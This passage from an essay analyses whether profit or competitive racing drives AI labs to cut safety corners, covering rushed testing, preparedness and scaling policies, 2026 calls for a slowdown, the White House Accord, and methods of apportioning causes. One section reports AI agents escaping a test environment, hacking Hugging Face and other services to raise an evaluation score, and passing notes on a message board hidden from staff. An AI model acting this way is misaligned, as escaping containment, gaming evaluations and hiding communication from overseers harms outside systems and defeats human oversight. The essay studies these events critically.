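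But OpenAI did rush to release ChatGPT while it was still testing GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was building a chatbot. ChatGPT was free at first, OpenAI called it a research preview, and its leaders did not expect much from it. The wish to beat Anthropic therefore explains the timing better than any hope of immediate income. ChatGPT's success then led Google to rush as well.

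Two former employees later complained publicly, one about products and the other about the race. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. They had worked there at the same time, but each probably described the pressure he had seen most of.

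OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference, and Leike left days later. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now sometimes had only days, and linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation may have helped, and a short test isn't always a poor one, but one tester told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

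These dates count against the simplest version of the profit explanation. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019, but the reports of rushed testing concern 2024 and 2025. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought it large revenues and turned Google into an alarmed competitor within weeks. Because the income and the close rivals arrived together, we cannot tell from the dates which of them shortened the tests.

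### A clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and deciding which safeguards they need. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, and to say publicly that it is making an adjustment. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

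This is close to the reasoning in Polborn's model, where a careful laboratory can relax once a less careful one has determined the level of danger. The last condition should stop OpenAI from dropping all the way to its rival's level of caution. But the reasoning is sound only if a second dangerous system adds little to the risk from the first. Suppose a reckless company releases a model that can help with a biological weapon, and 10,000 people with bad intentions use it. If OpenAI's model then reaches another 10,000 such people who would never have tried the first, the risk may roughly double. OpenAI would have to judge how much risk its own model adds while it was losing customers to the reckless company.

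The clause doesn't mention profit, and a nonprofit in the same race could have written it. It shows that OpenAI considers a rival's conduct a possible reason to lower its own standards, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would do so to protect its income or its place in the race.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. For months beforehand, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's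 staff did not know about.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left some training and testing in which models could use tools unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended the monitoring, and estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the computing power required explains the earlier gap. Even if it does, we can't tell whether profit or racing was to blame, because a laboratory that uses less computing power on monitoring both saves money and gets its results sooner.

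After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also attributed the delay to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had committed to pause development. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety until then.

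So a company with investors and close rivals did stop, at least briefly. Experts estimated that the computing for investigating the hack cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or $500 million every two weeks, so it could afford the investigation itself. The delay to research probably mattered more, and OpenAI called it a "great cost". But smaller experiments and work on products continued, so the pause was much easier to bear than a halt to sales would have been.

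OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its own agents had committed a break-in, and another one could have hurt its owners by bringing lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to go further and called for tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries". That request makes most sense if he thought OpenAI could not go much slower by itself without falling behind its rivals.

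### A lawsuit and a postponed share sale

Musk's lawsuit might have led to an official finding on how money affected OpenAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, and his lawyers argued that OpenAI had given up safety and openness to enrich investors and insiders after a large deal with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company and was trying to damage a competitor of the AI company he had founded in 2023.

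On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. As Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) points out, this left the alleged breach of charitable trust unresolved. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, it would be an "ill-advised moment". He also defended the company's complicated structure, saying OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

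The delay is a poor example of such a decision. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that the listing date had been 2027 for months, while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness and then to safety. In June the main reason was reportedly the price. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reports that advisers offered Altman a choice between listing sooner at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 for $1 trillion, and that he refused the lower figure. Altman may well have been sincere about safety by September, but waiting also suited the shareholders.

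### Means or end

On one reading of this history, OpenAI needed money because of rivalry. Its founders already wanted to beat Google when they had nothing to sell, and they accepted investors to stay in the race once it became too expensive for donors. On the other reading, money changed OpenAI's aims, as people with shares and investors with billions at stake gradually turned a project meant to keep AI safe into a company that has to keep growing.

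The first reading explains the changes in legal form much better. The founders discussed Google and the price of computers at length before they agreed to seek profit, and OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2019 and 2025. These reasons could be excuses, but Musk was pressing for billions a year in December 2018, after he had left OpenAI and had no shares in it to profit from.

The second reading explains what happened afterwards more convincingly. A nonprofit that decides the race has become too dangerous can stop and disappoint its donors. Stopping is far harder for a company that has taken billions from investors, even if the rival it was set up to beat turns out to be harmless. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, lost 13% of its market value in a day on the news that the share sale might be delayed. The Manhattan Project also continued after the German threat had ended, because by then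 its members had found other reasons to go on. OpenAI probably began seeking profit to stay in the race, and profit then became another reason not to leave.

The best evidence for telling the readings apart would come from the situation described in the Charter, in which a rival that OpenAI trusted was about to reach AGI. The founders' original reason for racing would then be gone, but the investors' reason would remain. If OpenAI helped the rival, that would support the first reading. If it found fault with the rival and kept racing, that would support the second, although its leaders might also keep racing because they wanted to be first, regardless of money.

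OpenAI's behavior when it has a comfortable lead would be a weaker test. If it hurries mainly because of rivals, it should slow down when they fall behind. It may have done so in April 2023, a month after releasing GPT-4, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". In December 2025, after Google had caught up, he declared a code red. But OpenAI may have held off on GPT-5 in 2023 because it was short of computers or ideas, and it kept releasing products throughout.

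Internal records of particular launches would also help, especially where earning income conflicted with keeping up in the race, such as a profitable product that took computing power away from research. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, according to The Decoder, but at the same time it built up a sales team to compete with Anthropic's coding tools. Coding tools bring in money and also speed up AI research, so either profit or racing could explain the decision.

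Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, tried to compete in the AI race without selling anything along the way. It promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said its business model would insulate safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". By late 2025 it had kept the promise in the narrow sense that it had investors but no products, and it had turned away an attempt by Meta to buy it. It was less insulated from rivals. Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, in the summer of 2025, and Sutskever took over the post. In a podcast interview that November, Sutskever still thought it was good to stay out of the market's "rat race", but he was no longer sure about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way, because he thought people need to see powerful AI to prepare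 for it. The company has published so little about its work that outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of customers has made it more careful.

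## Anthropic and the 2026 calls to slow AI development

Safe Superintelligence tried to escape commercial pressure by selling nothing. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had also left OpenAI, chose to compete commercially instead. Its founders thought a safety-minded company could improve the whole industry that way.

Dario Amodei sets out the theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies could adopt the safety methods Anthropic published, and they would have to match its good practices to attract the same staff. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Competition can work this way when the people a company wants to attract care about safety, unlike New York's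 drivers, who did not care about it when they chose a garage.

Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His theory also gives the company a reason to earn money even if its leaders do not care about wealth, because revenue pays for the computers that keep it near the front. Anthropic's commercial success is therefore little evidence of its motives, since a company that wanted influence would seek customers just as one that wanted profit would. We could tell the two apart only when safety required giving up money or market position. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In 2023 it also made a public promise about what it would do in such a case.

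### A promise that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

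In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the 2026 revision, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The warning was much narrower in 2023, however.

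Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's commitments that do not depend on rivals mostly concern openness and include a plan for improving safety, reports on the risks of its models and some outside review. A separate appendix covers "Commitments Related to Competitors". Time reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic also promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

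Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage from the policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

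Part of this argument resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful lab determines the danger for everyone. Gan's model is more favorable to a lone pause. Three labs each start with half their computing power in research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow down a little, to 35% of their computing power, rather than speeding up to fill the gap. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%. A rule that slowed all three equally would reduce it to about 6%, so a lone pause achieves roughly a quarter of the reduction that a joint one would. But the calculation assumes that all the labs are equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that the most careful lab would be the one to fall behind.

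Anthropic did not mention money among these reasons. But a company mainly afraid of losing customers could have given the same explanation, and Anthropic had far more customers to lose in 2026 than in 2023. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is better evidence, because outsiders can check whether the company keeps it.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that they were "gambling with our lives". He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, reportedly replied that Coxon was correct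 and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still had shares in OpenAI. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety, so his remark that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" was a prediction about the company.

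Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the models of the time. His plan had three steps:

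1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the lab was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need help from governments, including a waiver from competition law.
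3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Huamani and Chan describe four levels of ambition. The easiest agreement would ban uses such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on tests before release, harder still to set a speed limit for AI that improves itself, and hardest to slow or pause development in general.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. He did not think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an antitrust waiver before addressing safety, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was now part of SpaceX, also agreed. The idea already had support among the labs' staff, 1,134 of whom had written to the government in July, calling on it to find ways to control the speed of AI progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump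 rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

President Trump objected the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but said that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

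### Why they did not simply slow down

The heads of several competing labs had now said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Any of them could have slowed their own lab immediately, which raises the question of what held them back.

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves named rivalry as the obstacle to slowing down. Neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Anthropic was willing to admit evaluators even if no other company did, but it wanted limits on speed to apply to every company. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both stopped.

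This offer is good evidence that rivalry mattered, but it doesn't show that profit didn't matter. The labs in Gan's model care only about their own commercial stakes, and they would still be better off under a common rule because a catastrophe would ruin them all. Companies that wanted only profit could therefore have made the same offer. Amodei himself cited both commercial and national interests when he wrote that labs could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

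Anthropic's February promise makes its position more awkward. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time, and Amodei clearly thought the danger was serious. On that view, Anthropic had met both conditions for a delay, yet Amodei offered to slow down only with others. Anthropic could reply that leading in sales is different from having a comfortable technical lead, and that OpenAI was close behind. If so, the promise will rarely apply, because a lab in a close race can nearly always say its lead is too small.

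Profit was a second obstacle. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* mentions that Anthropic filed a draft for a share sale in June. Anthropic did not postpone the sale in September. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI postponed its own sale, although the delay also suited its shareholders.

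A joint slowdown would not have removed this obstacle. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and that AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth. If every lab slowed down equally, none would fall behind its rivals, but each might still get less for its shares.

Still, a share sale is ambiguous evidence, because a lab that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would also want to raise money for computers, just as OpenAI wanted investors in 2019. Postponing the sale would not have slowed Anthropic's research unless the company was short of money. The sale may matter more for its later effects, because the new shareholders will expect a return even if the founders wanted the money only to keep competing.

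Even if all the labs signed an agreement to slow down and their investors accepted lower returns, Trump's objection would remain, because China would not have signed. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes him as treating leadership in AI as a geopolitical contest. The prize in that contest is national power, not shareholder profit. His refusal also makes an agreement among the labs harder to reach, since they need the government's help to coordinate without breaking competition law.

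This national prize is partly about money. Trump has praised AI for the growth it will bring, and investment in data centres had lifted the economy and the stock market. But a president can want growth for votes, tax revenue or military strength, and these reasons would apply equally if the public owned the labs.

### China as an excuse

Some critics think the race with China is mostly a cover for profit. A company that tells the government that strict rules would help China may get weaker rules, and its claim is hard to disprove. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of China" in the industry, which helped justify pushing ahead.

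In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slight advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If nobody can answer, the labs' warnings about China look more like a convenient reason to do what they already wanted to do.

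Chinese developers also compete for the American labs' customers. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply. Mills reports that the American labs can earn a return on their spending only if they stop customers from switching to these models. An American executive who wants to stay ahead of China could therefore be motivated by national security or by his company's sales.

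The events of September count against the simplest version of this theory. If the labs' leaders had needed China only as an excuse for going fast, they would hardly have argued, with share sales approaching, that the United States could slow down. Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. The President answered that America had to win. Companies may have encouraged that belief for commercial reasons in the past, but it is now an obstacle to the slowdown they say they want.

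Amodei himself has not given up competing with China. In his November essay, he still wanted to restrict exports to China and wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. These views could be both sincere and good for Anthropic, which benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Other critics suspected that the slowdown itself would be profitable. In the headline of *Anthropic Armageddon*, the Washington Examiner says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial edge.

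This is worth taking seriously. If a law required every developer to pay for a $20 million audit of each new model, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a small company that gave its models away might have to close. Karpf argues that Amodei consistently favours rules of this kind, which would require others to do what Anthropic already does. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to letting "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules. Gomez has his own interests as a competitor, but they don't make his objection any weaker.

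A truce could also save the leading labs money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If all the labs slowed down by the same amount, the leader would stay ahead, which would suit Anthropic. This motive explains less well why Altman and Musk agreed so quickly, though they gave up little by agreeing to a plan that the government was unlikely to support.

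Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings are older than the companies. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried on a podcast about whether many organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

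People who own no shares in AI companies are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers, and employees who gave up valuable shares when they left their companies.

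Amodei's warnings began 13 years before 2026, which is strong evidence that his fear is sincere and that he did not invent it to sell shares that year. But Karpf already grants that Amodei means what he says, and objects instead to the remedy he proposes. A person can sincerely hold a belief for years and still prefer the solution that suits his company, so the long record of warnings is much stronger evidence against fraud than against bias.

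Alexander also retells a story from The New Yorker that suggests how hard it can be to separate the two motives, even within a single meeting. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise it on policy, and Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman seems to have treated raising money and winning as one question.

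### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan describes four layers of safety checks that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
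- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary and sets no penalties or limits on how fast the companies develop AI, although the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

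Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a lab that speeds up would still get its money sooner and be more likely to win the prize.

The audits could still make the labs safer. If they led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond to the lower danger by speeding up, raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. Without that response, the chance would fall further. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

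Gan probably overstates how much the labs would speed up. In his model, they can spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on research, leaving none for customers, because serving customers does not add to their payoff. A real company needs income from customers, so the wish for profit would slow research down by diverting chips from training the next model to answering customers' questions. Gan also does not model the audits themselves, so he cannot rule out that an auditor who found a serious fault would persuade a company to wait.

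Auditing every lab equally can also reduce the pressure to skip safety work, since no lab falls behind by doing checks that its rivals must do too. But the accord sets no length for the checks and no penalty for rushing them. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a reason to report each other's failures, but also to relax their own checks if they think everyone else has relaxed theirs.

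### A proposed law and talks with China

By November, Amodei supported a law, and in his second essay he proposed five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The last two went beyond the accord. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

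Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, wanted to go further. He told Mills in September that he did not believe AI could be scaled safely, and that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve their models. He also said people inside the companies were continually discussing whether to stop.

A lab could also keep training stronger models but reserve them for its own use, which would be evidence about its motives. An unreleased model brings in no money from customers, but it can help its developer build a better one. The lab would be giving up income to keep its place in the race. It might hope to earn the money back later, so profit could still be a motive, but a wish for quick sales would not easily explain the training.

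The American and Chinese governments had taken some small steps together. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation.

Either country can report an accident or keep nuclear weapons under human control without giving up its place in the race. A limit on speed would be harder to accept, because each government would have to trust the other to obey it.

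## Comparing the cases: when it makes sense to blame profit or racing

Governments and AI companies both find it hard to slow down alone, but only the companies have shareholders. The mix of profit, rivalry and other rewards was different in each earlier case.

| Case | Profit at stake | Rival | Other prize | Did the prize depend on safety? | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students in a contest with no prize** | No | Yes | Winning | Not applicable | None possible, but about 40% paid to compete |
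| **Structural biologists** | Hardly any | Yes | Scientific credit | Partly, since poor work earns less credit | Yes, in quality |
| **Bomb project until late 1944** | No | Germany, mostly imagined | Victory in a world war | Only in that the bomb had to work | Yes |
| **Bomb project in 1945** | No | Soviet Union, but distant | An earlier end to the war with Japan | Only in that the bomb had to work | The pace did not slow |
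| **Reactors after their sale** | Yes, more than before | No race | None | Largely, since shutdowns cost money | None found in everyday running |
| **New York garages** | Yes | Yes, in varying numbers | None | No | Yes, slightly more with more rivals |
| **Russian Covid-19 vaccine** | Yes | Yes | National prestige | Little at home, more abroad | Yes |
| **Nine vaccine companies** | Yes | Yes | Some credit | Yes | Not on phase 3 evidence |
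| **Google before ChatGPT** | Yes | No serious one | Little | Partly, since a bad chatbot could damage search | It waited |
| **Google after ChatGPT** | Yes | Yes | Perhaps pride | Less than before | Yes |
| **OpenAI, 2015 to 2018** | No | Google | Control over AI | No | No real test |
| **OpenAI since 2022** | Yes | Yes | Control over AI | Mostly not | Reports of rushed tests, but also a two-week pause |
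| **Anthropic, 2023 to 2026** | Yes | Yes | Influence over the industry | Mostly not | It dropped its promise to pause |

Neither a profit motive nor a rival was enough to produce shortcuts. The reactor owners wanted money but took no visible shortcuts in everyday operation, and the nine vaccine companies, which had both a profit motive and rivals, waited for their phase 3 results. Profit was not necessary either, since the biologists and the bomb builders hurried without it. It is harder to say whether a rival was necessary, because the bomb project kept up its pace in 1945 without a close rival but still faced a deadline from the war with Japan.

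The last column matches whether the prize depended on safety more closely than it matches profit or rivalry. This match deserves some suspicion, because once we know a company was careful, it is easy to decide that its prize depended on safety. The vaccine companies are the most convincing example, since regulators already expected phase 3 evidence before anyone signed a pledge.

The cases do not include a profit-seeking company that, like the ferry company with the old life rafts, has no rival and an income that does not depend on safety. The two profit-seekers without a serious rival, the reactor owners and Google before ChatGPT, both stood to lose money from visible faults. They may have been careful because they faced little competition or because carelessness would have been expensive, so these cases do not show that profit-seeking is harmless without a race.

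The cases are not a random sample, so counting them proves nothing. It is more useful to compare cases that differ mainly in one respect, such as Google before and after ChatGPT. Even perfect comparisons would not satisfy someone who thinks the question "was it profit or racing?" is confused, and there are several arguments for that view.

### Profit as part of the race

The first half of a football match does not cause the match, even though there would be no match without it, because it is part of the match. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain in *Causation* that the philosopher David Hume thought of a cause and its effect as distinct things, one of which regularly follows the other. They credit John Stuart Mill with a stricter rule, that a causal law must come from observation and cannot follow just from a definition or from the relation of a whole to its parts. David Lewis, who defined causes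 by what would have happened without them, also had to require that cause and effect be distinct, because otherwise his theory would have made the first half a cause of the match.

A race, by definition, needs a rival and a prize. If the prize is profit, profit is part of the race and cannot be a separate cause of it. Asking whether profit or the race made a lab careless would then treat a part and its whole as two alternatives.

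"Profit or racing?" compares a part with a whole, because racing involves both a prize, such as profit, and rivalry. A better question is how much the prize and the rivalry each matter. A ferry operator's decision to skip an engine check is distinct from both the fares and the competing boat, and either of these can change while the other stays the same. Similarly, a windfall clause takes away some of the prize but leaves the rivals, while a garage that opens across the road from another adds a rival but leaves the value of a customer much as it was.

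The hope of profit can also cause a race, in the ordinary sense of "cause", if it comes first. If three firms read that chatbots make money and each opens a laboratory, they hoped for profit before they had anyone to race. Max Tegmark's complaint that AI companies created the race by stalling regulation is a claim of this kind, and it is coherent whether or not it is true.

### Causes that multiply

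If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each of them laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing litres of mortar with numbers of bricks. Lewontin (2006) gives this example in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974 about attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes. Lewontin argues that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them.

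In physics, it can make sense to ask which of two causes contributed more. In the 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can calculate the force that each would exert alone, and the total force is the sum of the two. In Armstrong's model of an AI race, by contrast, a prize with no rival produces no carelessness, and neither does a rival with no prize. The separate effects add up to zero, although the two causes together can make a disaster likely.

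A common response is to divide up the differences between cases instead of asking about single events. Statisticians do this with analysis of variance. Suppose that the pressure to cut safety equals the prize times the rivalry, and that each of these is either 1 or 3. The four combinations then give pressures of 1, 3, 3 and 9. If labs are spread evenly over them, the prize accounts for 44% of the variation in pressure, the rivalry for 44% and their interaction for 11%.

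Now suppose that nine labs in ten have close rivals, while large and small prizes remain equally common. The same method attributes 81% of the variation to the prize, 15% to the rivalry and 4% to the interaction. Only the mix of labs has changed, and the prize and the rivals affect each lab as before. This illustrates Lewontin's main objection to the method, which is that its results describe a particular population at a particular time, not how the causes work. The New York garages are an extreme example. All of them sought profit, so the method would attribute none of the variation to profit-seeking.

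Gan tries another approach, which is to switch causes off in a model and see how far the risk falls. The causes in question are not profit and rivalry. One is the contest, in which a faster lab is likelier to win the prize. The other is the hazard externality, which means that each lab counts only its share of the danger it adds. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe is:

| | Speed helps to win the prize | Speed makes no difference to who wins |
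|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all the danger it adds** | 33% | 6% |

Removing both causes lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 27 points, or 39%. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%.

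This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. It has attractive properties, such as shares that always add up to 100%. But giving the two orders equal weight is a convention that isn't based on anything about AI labs. The choice of scale is also a convention. If we measure the danger as cumulative hazard instead of probability, the contest's share is 95% when the contest is removed first, 26% when it is removed last and 60% on average. The answer also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, the average share falls to 44%, which makes the externality the bigger cause.

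The same model lets us divide the blame between the prize and the rivals. Without the prize, the risk is 12%. With only one lab, it is 6% with or without the prize, assuming that one lab creates as much danger as three together at the same speed. The prize gets 91% of the blame if we remove it first and none if we remove it last. The rivals get 100% if we remove them first and 9% if we remove them last. Averaged over the two orders, the prize gets 46% of the blame and the rivals get 54%.

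These figures mostly reflect the arithmetic. When an effect is one factor times another, removing either factor first eliminates the whole effect, which leaves nothing for the second removal to change. Averaging over the two orders therefore gives each factor 50%, even if the prize is enormous and the rival is barely competing. The rivals get slightly more than half here only because removing them also removes the externality.

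A court that has to divide a bill between two defendants may reasonably use a convention like this, but that doesn't show that profit accounted for 46% of a lab's decision.

### Motives in reserve

Suppose a lab skips a month of testing. Its chief executive wants the income from an early launch, its chief scientist wants to be first, and both demand the cut. Either demand would have been enough, so the lab would still have skipped the tests if one of the two motives had been absent. The counterfactual test therefore implies that neither motive caused the shortcut, which can't be right.

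A similar problem arises in law when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Wright and Puppe discuss this case, and the solution they favour includes the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright proposed in 1985. The test starts with a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the result. A condition in the set is a cause if the others would not have been enough without it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe Wright's work as the most successful and influential in its area in recent years.

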